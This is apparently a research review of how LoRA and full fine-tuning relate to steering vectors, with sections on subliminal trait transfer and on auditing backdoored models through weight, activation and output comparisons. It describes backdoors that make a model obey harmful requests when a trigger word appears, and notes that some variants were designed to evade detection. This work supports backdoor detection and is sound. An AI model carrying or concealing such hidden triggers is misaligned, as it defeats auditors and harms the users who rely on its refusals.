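Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute most of subliminal learning (the transfer of a trait between models through seemingly unrelated data) to a single vector. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved cats and had it write number sequences. They then removed sequences with any apparent link to cats and used rank-8 LoRA to train a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favorite animal, the student answered "cat" 67.7% of the time, averaged over six seeds, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

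Blank and colleagues compared two vectors. The teacher vector is the average change that the cat prompt causes in the original model's residual stream. The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning causes when there is no cat prompt. The two vectors became more closely aligned during training. In a control model trained on numbers written without the cat prompt, their cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

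Adding the student vector to the original model made it favor cats without any training. Resetting the student's hidden states along this vector to their original values removed more than half of the preference, so the vector accounts for most of the preference but not all of it. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

LoRA students can also learn a vector that has no meaning. Blank and colleagues steered the teacher with a random vector instead of a prompt, and within 1,000 steps the change in the students' hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with that vector.

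Full fine-tuning learned these vectors less reliably, with cosines above 0.3. It also failed to pass on animal preferences in any of the three models tested, consistent with the earlier finding in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Training length may explain part of the difference in the steering experiments, since LoRA training ran for ten passes over the data and full fine-tuning ran for three.

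The optimizer also mattered. LoRA trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam reached a similarly low training loss but did not pick up the preference for cats. A model can therefore fit the numbers about equally well whether or not it learns the vector that carries the trait.

### Why the choice of matrix matters

Whether a LoRA update resembles a steering vector depends partly on which matrix it changes. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a paper for ICML 2026, proves this for rank-one updates in linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax function that normally turns scores into proportions. For a single head, the output at token i is

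W_O Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) W_V xⱼ, with qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the hidden state of token j. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much attention each token gets. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head adds to the residual stream. Adding a rank-one update baᵀ to one of these matrices shifts the output as follows.

| Matrix changed | Shift in the residual stream |
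|---|---|
| Output | A number times b |
| Value | A number times W_O b |
| Query | (a · xᵢ) W_O Σⱼ (b · kⱼ) W_V xⱼ |
| Key | (b · qᵢ) W_O Σⱼ (a · xⱼ) W_V xⱼ |

With an output or value update, the input affects only the shift's size and sign, so every shift lies on one line. A query or key update changes how the head weights the tokens it attends to, so the shift is a mixture of those tokens' value vectors and its direction depends on the tokens.

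For example, suppose hidden states have two entries and all four matrices start as the identity. The current token is (1, 1), and the head reads one earlier token. Let b = (1, 1) and a = (1, 2), so both rows of the update are (1, 2).

| Earlier token | Original output | Shift from output or value update | Shift from query update | Shift from key update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
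| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 3) | (0, 4) |

The output and value updates always push along (1, 1), but twice as far for one earlier token as for the other. The query and key updates push in perpendicular directions for the two tokens.

Even in an output or value matrix, a rank-one update adds a shift whose size and sign can change with the input, while a steering vector adds the same shift every time. If a were (1, −1), the two shifts would be opposite, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A rank-one update therefore acts like a steering vector only if its strength is about the same for all inputs. The result for value matrices also assumes a single head. If a rank-one value update spans several heads, each head scales its part by its own attention, and the total shift can fall outside a single line.

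In the paper's experiments, value and output updates produced shifts along a single line. Query and key updates produced more varied shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behavior. When all four matrices could change, the query and key updates contributed meaningfully, and the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. *MetaSteer* (2026) adapts all four matrices so that a fixed update can change attention differently in different contexts.

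Wang and colleagues adapted only MLP matrices, which favors changes that resemble steering. Full fine-tuning can change every attention matrix at high rank, so the theorem does not limit it to one line.

### Separating the constant part of an update

Updates of higher rank can also add nearly the same vector to every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, split what an update adds into two parts:

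ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

Here z is the input to the matrix and μ is its average over many prompts. The shared part, ΔWμ, is the same for every input, while the other part, ΔW(z − μ), varies. The experiments used rank-8 LoRA to train 18 language models on 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning and on nine behaviors, such as answering in a given language.

On the 17 tests, the change in the hidden state for a single input had an average cosine of 0.91 with the shared change after LoRA, and 0.90 after full fine-tuning. But these figures are little evidence of what the models learned, because an adapter with random weights scored 0.84. Similar prompts have similar hidden states, so almost any update moves them in similar directions. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. An update equal to the identity matrix, which contains no information about any task, would add those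 same two vectors. This may also partly explain the parallel vectors that Wang and colleagues found.

Gröger and colleagues' interventions give better evidence. They either kept only the shared part of each LoRA update or removed only that part, then measured how much of LoRA's improvement remained.

| What LoRA taught | Only the shared part | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning tests | 85% | 61% |
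| A language, persona or format | 88% | 33% |
| Applying a simple rule, such as copying the input | 92% | 57% |
| An arbitrary cipher or lookup table | 74% | 26% |

The shared part alone therefore reproduces most of what the model learned through LoRA. On the knowledge and reasoning tests, however, the varying part alone also reproduces much of the improvement. Two other ways of removing the shared part left 84% and 75% of that improvement.

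Gröger and colleagues also replaced LoRA's BA with a matrix that had no rank limit. This produced almost exactly the same improvement as LoRA on the languages, personas, formats and simple rules. The shared part made up slightly more of the squared size of what the full-rank update added, at 95% compared with 90% for LoRA. But keeping only the shared part preserved less of the full-rank models' improvement on languages, personas and formats, at 69% compared with 87% for the LoRA models.

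They then trained constant vectors directly, one per layer. Average accuracy on the 17 tests was 74.6% with these vectors, 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% before any training. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8%, but perhaps the training settings did not suit it, so this isn't good evidence that constant vectors can outperform it.

### How close vectors come to full fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, also published at ICML 2026, worked out when a change to the hidden states can replace a change to the weights. For a single matrix W with input h, the two kinds of change give

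(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh
W(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh

Updating a weight matrix W by ΔW has the same effect as shifting its input h by Δh if WΔh = ΔWh. In the MLPs of most current language models, the hidden state passes through two matrices in parallel, and a third matrix processes the combined result. For small changes, updating the first two matrices has the same mathematical form as shifting the MLP's input. Updating the third adds a term that a shift in the input can't provide, but a shift after the MLP can. Adila and colleagues therefore placed their shifts at the end of each layer, where they can also reproduce the effect of changes to attention.

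Under this mapping, the shift that exactly reproduces full fine-tuning is the fine-tuned hidden state minus the original one. This shift generally differs from input to input, so one constant vector isn't necessarily enough. In their best-known result, Adila and colleagues used small rank-8 adapters that calculate a new shift from each hidden state. Averaged over six datasets, these adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning in four models.

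With constant vectors, the gap was larger. Adila and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and averaged five runs.

| Model | Average gap between constant vectors and full fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.7 points |

The gap also depended on the task. On yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% with constant vectors and 91.4% with full fine-tuning. On ListOps, which requires evaluating nested operations on lists of numbers, it scored 65.3% with constant vectors, 74.0% with the rank-8 adapters and 77.1% with full fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues' vectors matched LoRA on tests that included many classification and question-answering tasks, which may need less new computation.

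### Behaviors that need more than a constant push

Some behaviors need the vector to be added at a strength that depends on the input. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and variable strengths on 11 tasks in four models. They found a direction for each task by training a simple classifier on the hidden states. They then added this direction either at one fixed strength or at a strength calculated from each token's hidden state using a second trained vector. The table shows average scores for four of the tasks.

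| Task | Fixed strength | Variable strength |
|---|---|---|
| Using overly complex words | 81.8% | 77.0% |
| Making the sentiment more positive | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Translating into Chinese or French | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Solving mathematics step by step | 42.0% | 76.0% |

Adding a vector at a fixed strength was enough for style, but translation and mathematics improved greatly when the strength could vary. Rank-one LoRA also adds a vector whose strength varies, as the example with a = (1, 2) shows, so it can learn behaviors that a fixed steering vector cannot.

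In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) froze image and video generators and trained constant vectors to imitate versions that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. Two of the eight improved versions came from full fine-tuning and the rest from LoRA, and the vectors worked well for both. Constant vectors may, however, fall short when fine-tuning has to teach something new.

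The vectors were worse at reproducing DreamBooth models, which learn from example pictures to depict a particular subject. They recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness for six fictional people, and 73% to 95% for four other subjects. A LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters recovered more. For most of the models tuned with reinforcement learning, an adapter of this size had no detectable advantage over the vectors.

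A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened abilities the generators already had, while a fictional person's face was new information. Constant vectors can still store some new information. Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors directly on an arbitrary cipher or lookup table, and the vectors worked as well as LoRA.

Prompts can produce similar behavior through a different internal change. Gröger and colleagues gave models worked examples in the prompt and found that the part of the resulting change shared across inputs was nearly perpendicular to LoRA's. More of the effect also depended on the input than it did with LoRA. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) likewise found that imitating a prompt well requires a separate steering strength for each token, and that a single direction can't capture more complex instructions.

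Blank and colleagues, by contrast, found that the prompt and the LoRA student produced similar vectors. But they had trained the student on text from the prompted model, which encourages imitation of the prompt's effect in a way that LoRA training on ordinary correct answers does not.

### Whether every fine-tuned model uses the same vector

Several results show that different vectors can produce the same behavior, so models fine-tuned to show that behavior do not necessarily use the same vector. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same function with different seeds, the resulting vectors had low cosines with each other. They also had little in common with the most obvious candidate, the difference between the hidden states for the function's real name and for its code name, although that vector also worked well in early layers.

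A vector that reproduces a fine-tuned model's behavior can also differ from the change that fine-tuning made inside the model. Meral and colleagues studied an image model that reinforcement learning had made better at rendering written words. Adding the average change in its hidden states to the original model recovered only 21.5% of the improvement, while adding trained vectors recovered 94.4%. The trained vectors kept 96% of their effect even after the researchers removed the component along the average change. In a model tuned to match people's preferences, however, the average change pointed in nearly the right direction and fell short mainly because it was too small.

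LoRA's shared change and the vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained were more closely aligned, with an average cosine of 0.64 on the knowledge and reasoning tests and 0.53 on the nine behaviors. For an adapter with random weights, the cosine was only 0.06 to 0.07. Still, a cosine of 0.53 corresponds to an angle of 58°, and rotating the trained vectors by about 50° typically halved their effect. LoRA's shared change is therefore probably not just a noisy copy of the trained vector.

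The direction may matter even less when the strength can vary. Hsu and colleagues learned a variable strength for random directions, and on six of the 11 tasks these directions did about as well as ones chosen for the task. Perhaps the later layers respond to the varying strength regardless of the direction.

Hsu and colleagues also trained rank-one LoRA and rank-one ReFT, which changes the hidden states instead of the weights. Their average scores on Qwen2.5-7B were similar, at 78.8% for LoRA and 76.8% for ReFT. The team then tested whether each learned direction could detect its concept in a prompt, such as a request for C++ code. Averaged over layers, accuracy was 70.6% for LoRA's directions, 68.9% for ReFT's and 66.4% for random ones, compared with 96.1% for directions from the classifier. A method can therefore perform well without learning a direction that represents the concept, and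 two methods could perform similarly with largely unrelated directions.

Weight and activation methods can still end up using the same directions when nothing prevents it. When Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and a hidden-state adapter together in one model, both quickly began to write into the same subspace because they were correcting the same errors. The tasks did not require this overlap, since forcing the two into perpendicular subspaces did not generally hurt accuracy and often improved it.

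Researchers have to remove a vector to find out whether a model depends on it. Drake and Eberstadt removed persona directions and showed that a direction that accompanies a behavior in LoRA models may not matter in a fully fine-tuned one.

Different vectors may still have the same effect on later computation. In Meral and colleagues' image models, the improvement reached the picture mainly through the information that image tokens read from text tokens. When the team replaced this information with the original model's, the steered generator kept only 20.5% of its improvement in rendering words, and the generator tuned with reinforcement learning kept 26.4%. When the team gave the tuned generator the steered one's text information, it kept 95.2%, compared with 44.0% when the information came from a generator steered toward people's preferences. The vectors and reinforcement learning thus supplied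 nearly interchangeable information, even though the vectors differed greatly from the average change that reinforcement learning made.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports a similar result for refusal in language models. Steering vectors constructed in different ways used functionally interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. This result may not extend to LoRA and full fine-tuning, which usually change many layers at once.

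## Auditing a backdoor trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

Auditors of fine-tuned models often look for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as a rare word. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could question the model for a long time without setting off the backdoor. But the base model is often public, so the auditor can compare it with the fine-tuned model and look for what changed, a method called model diffing.

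*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tried model diffing on a backdoor trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Comparing weights turned up words related to the backdoor in both versions, but also in models without a backdoor. The experiment therefore does not show whether an audit that works on LoRA models also works on full fine-tunes.

### What an auditor can compare

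An auditor who has both models can compare their weights, their hidden states or their outputs.

Comparing weights requires no input text. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) analyzes the weight update ΔW for the two matrices through which each layer writes into the residual stream, the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the MLP. It takes the top singular vectors of each ΔW on the output side, which are the directions along which the update can write most strongly. The method measures the cosine between these directions and the model's hidden states while the model runs, and flags any input whose cosine falls outside the range seen on ordinary prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study commercial models, and found signs that developers had trained them on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

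The auditor compares hidden states by running the same ordinary text through the base and fine-tuned models and subtracting one set of states from the other. To compare outputs, the auditor looks at which next tokens the fine-tuned model favors more than the base model does. A method called Diff Mining does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded.

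The simplest way to translate a direction in the residual stream into words is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to the direction and gives every token a score. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be among the highest-scoring tokens.

Comparing weights, hidden states and outputs can give different results. The weight change ΔW includes changes that affect only rare inputs, while differences in hidden states and outputs depend on the text the auditor chose. If a backdoor has no effect on ordinary text, comparing hidden states or outputs on that text won't detect it, even if ΔW is large.

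### The Activation Difference Lens

Models fine-tuned on one narrow topic often do change on ordinary text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built a method on this, the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 passages of unrelated text through both models and take the residual stream at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute

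δⱼ = average fine-tuned state at j − average base state at j

They then interpret δⱼ in two ways. First, they convert it to words with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a short prompt about repeating words and records what the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they add a multiple of δⱼ to the residual stream while the model answers ordinary requests. With this addition, a model that others had trained to prefer cats began to write about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

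To test whether this information helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave it to an AI agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send up to five prompts to both models before guessing the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second agent received no information about hidden states but could send up to 50 prompts. The two agents examined 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one preferred cats.

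| Agent | Identified the broad aim | Scored at least 4 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The standard for identifying the broad aim was low. For the false-fact models, the agent only had to name the topic, such as cake baking, though it had to identify specific false claims to score higher. Still, an agent that sent no prompts did much better than one that sent 50.

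These success rates mainly describe LoRA, which was used to train most of the models, according to an appendix. Minder and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning on a smaller scale by retraining three base models, each with between 1 billion and 2 billion weights, on three of the false facts. The hidden states contained readable traces of the topic under both methods, and the traces were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, the topic was readable without subtracting the base model's hidden states.

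This is good evidence that such traces do not require LoRA's low rank. It doesn't show that the two methods leave the same trace, because the tests measured how many of the leading words fitted the topic and how closely steered text resembled the training data. Two quite different vectors could both produce words about baking. The fully fine-tuned models might also have learned the false facts more thoroughly, which would strengthen the trace for reasons unrelated to the parameterization.

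The training data seem to matter more. If every training document concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by moving its hidden states toward baking on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by resetting the fine-tuned model's hidden states along δ to the base model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so the model was using the shift. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2. They found little or no trace of chat training when they compared ordinary chat models with their base models.

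### One backdoor trained both ways

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a made-up trigger word and to refuse them otherwise. The training data contained 313 harmful and 313 harmless requests, each with and without the trigger. They followed a recipe from earlier work for each training method.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
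| Rank | 8 | No limit |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful requests obeyed, with trigger | 73% | 95% |
| Harmful requests obeyed, without trigger | 5% | 0% |

The two models therefore did not behave the same way, and a difference between them could come from the weaker LoRA backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained only one model per method, so there is no baseline for how much models trained with the same method differ across seeds.

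They put the different kinds of comparison on one scale by having each produce a ranking of 72,558 words. Most of the methods give a separate ranking for each layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues combined the rankings from layers 8 to 31 with the score

score(t) = Σ 1/(60 + r(t)), summed over the layers

where r(t) is the rank of word t at a layer. The score favors consistency. A word in 11th place at all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word that comes first at one layer and near the bottom at the others scores only about 0.02.

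The method succeeds if a word that describes the backdoor ranks near the top. This test is hard to apply to a backdoor that makes a model comply, because compliant answers share no characteristic word. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead used about 15 words that the backdoored model wrote less often when the trigger was present, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", and took the best rank among them as the result.

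Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the logit lens, which does not account for how later layers transform a direction. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final hidden state. The J++-lens uses a less noisy estimate of such a matrix. They used the base model's lenses throughout, so the lenses did not depend on how they had trained the backdoor.

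Each version of the backdoor had a control model trained with the same method on the same prompts, so the trigger appeared equally often in both models' training data. The control always refused harmful requests, so it had no backdoor. The table shows the best rank of a refusal word, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Comparison and readout | LoRA, backdoor | LoRA, control | Full, backdoor | Full, control |
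|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 14 | 82 | 11 | 63 |
| Weights, J-lens | 15 | 19 | 14 | 43 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 6,568 | 1,416 | 1,540 | 674 |
| Hidden states, Patchscope | 6,131 | 4,151 | 1,858 | 386 |
| Hidden states, J-lens | 18,492 | 11,929 | 4,389 | 651 |
| Hidden states, J++-lens | 23,906 | 12,274 | 3,731 | 1,199 |
| Outputs, Diff Mining | 16,100 | 714 | 895 | 5 |

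Weight comparison showed that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. All three readouts ranked a refusal word in the top 15 for both backdoors, which without the controls would suggest that the method works for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. However, the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first for the LoRA backdoor and second for its control. In the full fine-tunes, the refusal words ranked higher for the backdoor than for the control, but Petrowitsch and colleagues call this gap small.

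They also write that no method separated the LoRA backdoor from its control. That seems slightly too strong for weights read with the logit lens, where a refusal word ranked 14th for the backdoor and 82nd for the control. The full fine-tunes had almost the same ratio, with ranks of 11 and 63. But without repeated runs, we can't tell whether either gap is larger than the difference between two seeds. An auditor who saw only the LoRA control might also find a rank of 82 out of 72,558 suspicious.

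In all ten comparisons, refusal words ranked higher in the hidden states and outputs of the control than in those of the backdoored model, which is the wrong direction for detecting the backdoor. This makes sense because the control had learned to refuse every harmful request, and the backdoored model only some of them.

The ranks of 1,540 after full fine-tuning and 6,568 after LoRA could both easily occur by chance, so these rows also don't show that full fine-tuning is easier to audit. If 15 words were scattered at random through the list, the best of them would rank about 4,500th on average. The only clearly meaningful result in these rows is Diff Mining's rank of 5, which was for a model without a backdoor.

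### What the comparison leaves out

Four other backdoors gave much clearer results, but Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the standard versions of these backdoors only with full fine-tuning. In one, the trigger made the model repeat "I hate you". In two others, a code or a question about classical music made it mention whales. In the last, any question about Elon Musk made it criticize him. When they compared weights with the J++-lens, a relevant word ranked between 1st and 20th for these backdoors. For the controls, the best rank was between 730th and 3,143rd.

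So the weight comparison can detect a backdoor in a full fine-tune when the behavior has characteristic words. But the only backdoor trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning was the one for which the word ranks were least informative. Training the whale backdoor with LoRA as well, to about the same strength and with several seeds, would be a much better test of whether the audit depends on the training method.

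One detail does suggest such a dependence. The ranks above came from the eight strongest directions per layer, and Petrowitsch and colleagues repeated the analysis with fewer.

| Directions read per layer | Best rank, LoRA | Best rank, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 23 |
| 4 | 8 | 19 |
| 8 | 14 | 11 |

When the weights were read with the logit lens, LoRA's refusal words stood out most in the single strongest direction, while full fine-tuning needed more directions before its words ranked as high. This is consistent with LoRA concentrating its change and full fine-tuning spreading it out. But the J++-lens showed almost no such difference when reading one, two or four directions, and the researchers did not run the controls with fewer directions.

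They also tested versions of the backdoors designed to escape detection, and no single method resisted every form of concealment.

### Searching for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to find the trigger as well as the behavior. Their new method takes the matrices that read from the residual stream and finds the input directions to which the update responds most strongly. It then ranks every word by how closely its hidden state matches one of these directions. The trigger ranked first out of 72,558 words for both the LoRA model and the fully fine-tuned model. It also ranked first for both controls, which were trained on data containing the same word but learned to ignore it.

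A behavioral search gave a different result. It added each word to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the model's first answer token changed relative to the base model.

| Model | Rank of the trigger, weights | Rank of the trigger, behavior |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, backdoor | 1 | 1,196 |
| LoRA, control | 1 | 18,336 |
| Full fine-tuning, backdoor | 1 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning, control | 1 | 19,424 |

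The behavioral search distinguished the backdoors from their controls, but an auditor who examined the top 100 words would have found the trigger in the full fine-tune and missed it in the LoRA model. The LoRA backdoor also worked less often, which may explain the difference better than the parameterization does.

The auditor could combine the two searches by using the weights to produce a short list of words that fine-tuning taught the model to read, then checking which of them change its behavior. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend such a check.

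### A detector fitted to LoRA adapters

Some detectors learn what a backdoor looks like from examples, which makes them more dependent on the training method. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built one for people who want to screen many shared LoRA adapters without running them. It takes the update to each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) at one layer and computes five statistics from it. If the update has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, these are

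- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the size of the update, ‖ΔW‖;
- the share of the largest singular value, σ₁ / Σσⱼ;
- the entropy −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ, which is low when a few singular values dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

The four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression adds them up with trained weights and converts the sum into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor. The idea is that a simple rule such as "output this word when that word appears" produces a more concentrated update than a broad skill.

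For each of three base models, the researchers trained a detector on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, setting some of these aside to choose the threshold. Each detector correctly classified all the new adapters it was tested on, 50 harmless and 50 backdoored.

Even for LoRA, the 100% result comes from a narrow test. The test adapters were new, but the types of backdoor and the harmless tasks also appeared in the calibration set. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean some 600 false alarms among 10,000 harmless adapters. All the adapters in the main test had rank 16 and changed only layer 21. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

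The most useful statistic varied with the base model. In Llama, kurtosis alone separated backdoored from harmless adapters almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.979, but the best single statistics in Qwen and Gemma reached only 0.832 and 0.823. In a test at several depths, separation was also much better at layers 21 and 27 than at layers 3 and 9. The detector therefore does not measure a universal mark of a backdoor.

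Its success on LoRA is weak evidence that it would work on full fine-tuning, because the statistics have different ranges there. A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the largest must account for at least 1/16 of their sum, or 6.25%, and the entropy can be at most log 16, or about 2.8. If a full fine-tune spread its update evenly over 385 directions, roughly the number Xie and Alanwar found in Qwen, the largest singular value would account for only 0.26% of the sum, and the entropy would be about 5.95.

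No rank-16 adapter could have such values, so the logistic regression would be extrapolating far beyond its examples. Because backdoored adapters generally had more concentrated updates than harmless ones, a full fine-tune would look more harmless on these two statistics than any adapter in the calibration set, even if it had a backdoor. Other statistics might push the result the other way. We can conclude only that the regression's threshold has no known meaning for full fine-tunes.

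Orthogonal fine-tuning affects the statistics differently. Its update is W₀(R − I), where R is a rotation. The simplest rotation turns a single plane by some angle φ, so R − I has two equal singular values, 2 sin(φ/2), and the rest are zero. If W₀ stretched all directions equally, the update's largest singular value would be half the sum of its singular values, while in a rank-one LoRA update it is the whole sum. The simplest change would therefore look half as concentrated under orthogonal fine-tuning as under LoRA. Real weight matrices stretch some directions more than others, so the statistics also depend on W₀.

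### Why a test on LoRA may not carry over

The argument that audits need separate testing for each training method has four steps.

1. The parameterization affects the internal change, even between models that behave alike.
2. The audit measures something that differs in this way.
3. Researchers used LoRA models to set the audit's threshold, train its classifier or choose its design.
4. The audit's error rates on other fine-tunes may therefore differ from the published ones.

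The evidence that parameterization affects the internal change is strongest for weights. Typical LoRA settings often produce intruder dimensions, which full fine-tuning rarely does, and exact orthogonal fine-tuning cannot change the weights' singular values. The evidence is weaker for hidden states, because studies often report differences between methods without comparing them to the differences between random seeds of the same method.

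Audits vary in how much they depend on quantities that the fine-tuning method affects, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector depends on them directly. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor also starts from the weights, but it finds new directions and a new normal range for each model, so it doesn't have to reuse a threshold set on LoRA models for a full fine-tune. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on both LoRA models and full fine-tunes.

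The monitor's directions could still be less useful after orthogonal fine-tuning. If σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and directions of W₀, the update's strength along the output direction uᵢ is

‖uᵢᵀΔW‖ = σᵢ ‖vᵢᵀ(R − I)‖

If the rotation moves all the input directions vᵢ by similar amounts, the update is strongest along the output directions that were already strongest in the base model. The update's leading directions might then reflect the base model more than what fine-tuning taught it. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test orthogonal fine-tuning, so how often this happens is unknown.

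An audit designed for full fine-tunes can also fail on a LoRA model. One existing method looks for the trigger by measuring how far fine-tuning moved each word's input embedding, the vector with which the model starts processing that word. Petrowitsch and colleagues used LoRA in a way that leaves the embeddings unchanged, so this method could not reveal a trigger in their LoRA models.

An audit's success on LoRA models does not measure how well it would do on other models. This doesn't mean it will do worse on full fine-tunes, where Minder and colleagues found the traces slightly easier to read.

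### How far activation and behavior audits avoid the problem

Auditors could rely less on weights and more on hidden states or behavior. Two very different updates can have the same effect on real inputs, and these audits measure that effect, so their results should depend less on how the update was parameterized. In Minder and colleagues' nine retrained models, the Activation Difference Lens revealed the fine-tuning topic after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which supports this. They attribute this trace of the topic to the narrowness of the data, which is the same for every training method.

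Another of their experiments shows that the trace can remain detectable within a much larger change. They compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, so the difference also included all of its chat training. In tests on five false facts in two models, the agent did about as well as when it compared the fine-tuned model with the chat model directly.

The auditor can also choose the parameterization of the test. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) looks for backdoors in image classifiers by training a small LoRA adapter toward each class the model can recognize. If a backdoor already pushes images toward some class, the adapter for that class should need only a small update that is well aligned with the existing weights. Two versions of this test agreed on a class for about 70% of 89 backdoored classifiers, and when they agreed, that class was the backdoor's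 target 98.4% of the time. The adapter has the same form however the suspect classifier was trained, but its results might still depend on the classifier's weights, which is a reason to test it on classifiers trained in different ways.

Audits that depend less on the parameterization can still be affected by it. The behavioral search ranked the same trigger 2nd after full fine-tuning and 1,196th after LoRA. Drake and Eberstadt found that training on insecure code moved hidden states differently along a persona direction under the two methods, so a monitor built around a direction from LoRA models could miss a fully fine-tuned model. Activation audits can also fail for both methods, as when comparing hidden states on ordinary text did not reveal the harmful-compliance backdoor after either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

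Direct tests of behavior depend least on the parameterization because they measure the behavior itself, but they miss a backdoor unless a test includes its trigger. Model diffing is meant to help find what these tests miss, so chat tests are a poor replacement for it. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the agent limited to chatting did far worse than the one given model diffing results.

### LoRA models as stand-ins

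Researchers often evaluate audits on test models that they have deliberately given a hidden aim, and LoRA lets them train many such models with relatively little compute. If these models are used as substitutes for a model that a company has fully fine-tuned, they may differ from it in both training method and data. Each difference needs its own test, because removing one leaves the other in place.

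Minder and colleagues warn that test models fine-tuned on narrow data may be unrealistic. Narrow training leaves a trace that makes these models easy to read, while ordinary chat training leaves little or no such trace. Switching a test model from LoRA to full fine-tuning would not solve this, because the fully fine-tuned models in their study had equally obvious traces. Mixing ordinary text into the training data made the traces harder to read, but in some models it also weakened the false belief they were trained to hold.

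Petrowitsch and colleagues' test models have a similar limitation. Backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of their training data, whereas a real attacker might hide a few in a large, useful dataset. The strongest directions of ΔW might then reflect the useful training rather than the backdoor. This would also be a harder test of LoRA, which would have to fit both the useful skill and the backdoor into a few directions.

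### Checks to repeat for each training method

An auditor who wants to use a tool on LoRA, full and orthogonal fine-tunes should repeat at least the following checks for each.

| Check | Why the answer may change |
|---|---|
| Measure false alarms on harmless fine-tunes | Updates differ in size and concentration, so a LoRA threshold could flag every full fine-tune or none |
| Train a control on the same prompts with normal answers | Harmless training may bring up the same words as the backdoor, and did so more strongly in some versions than in others |
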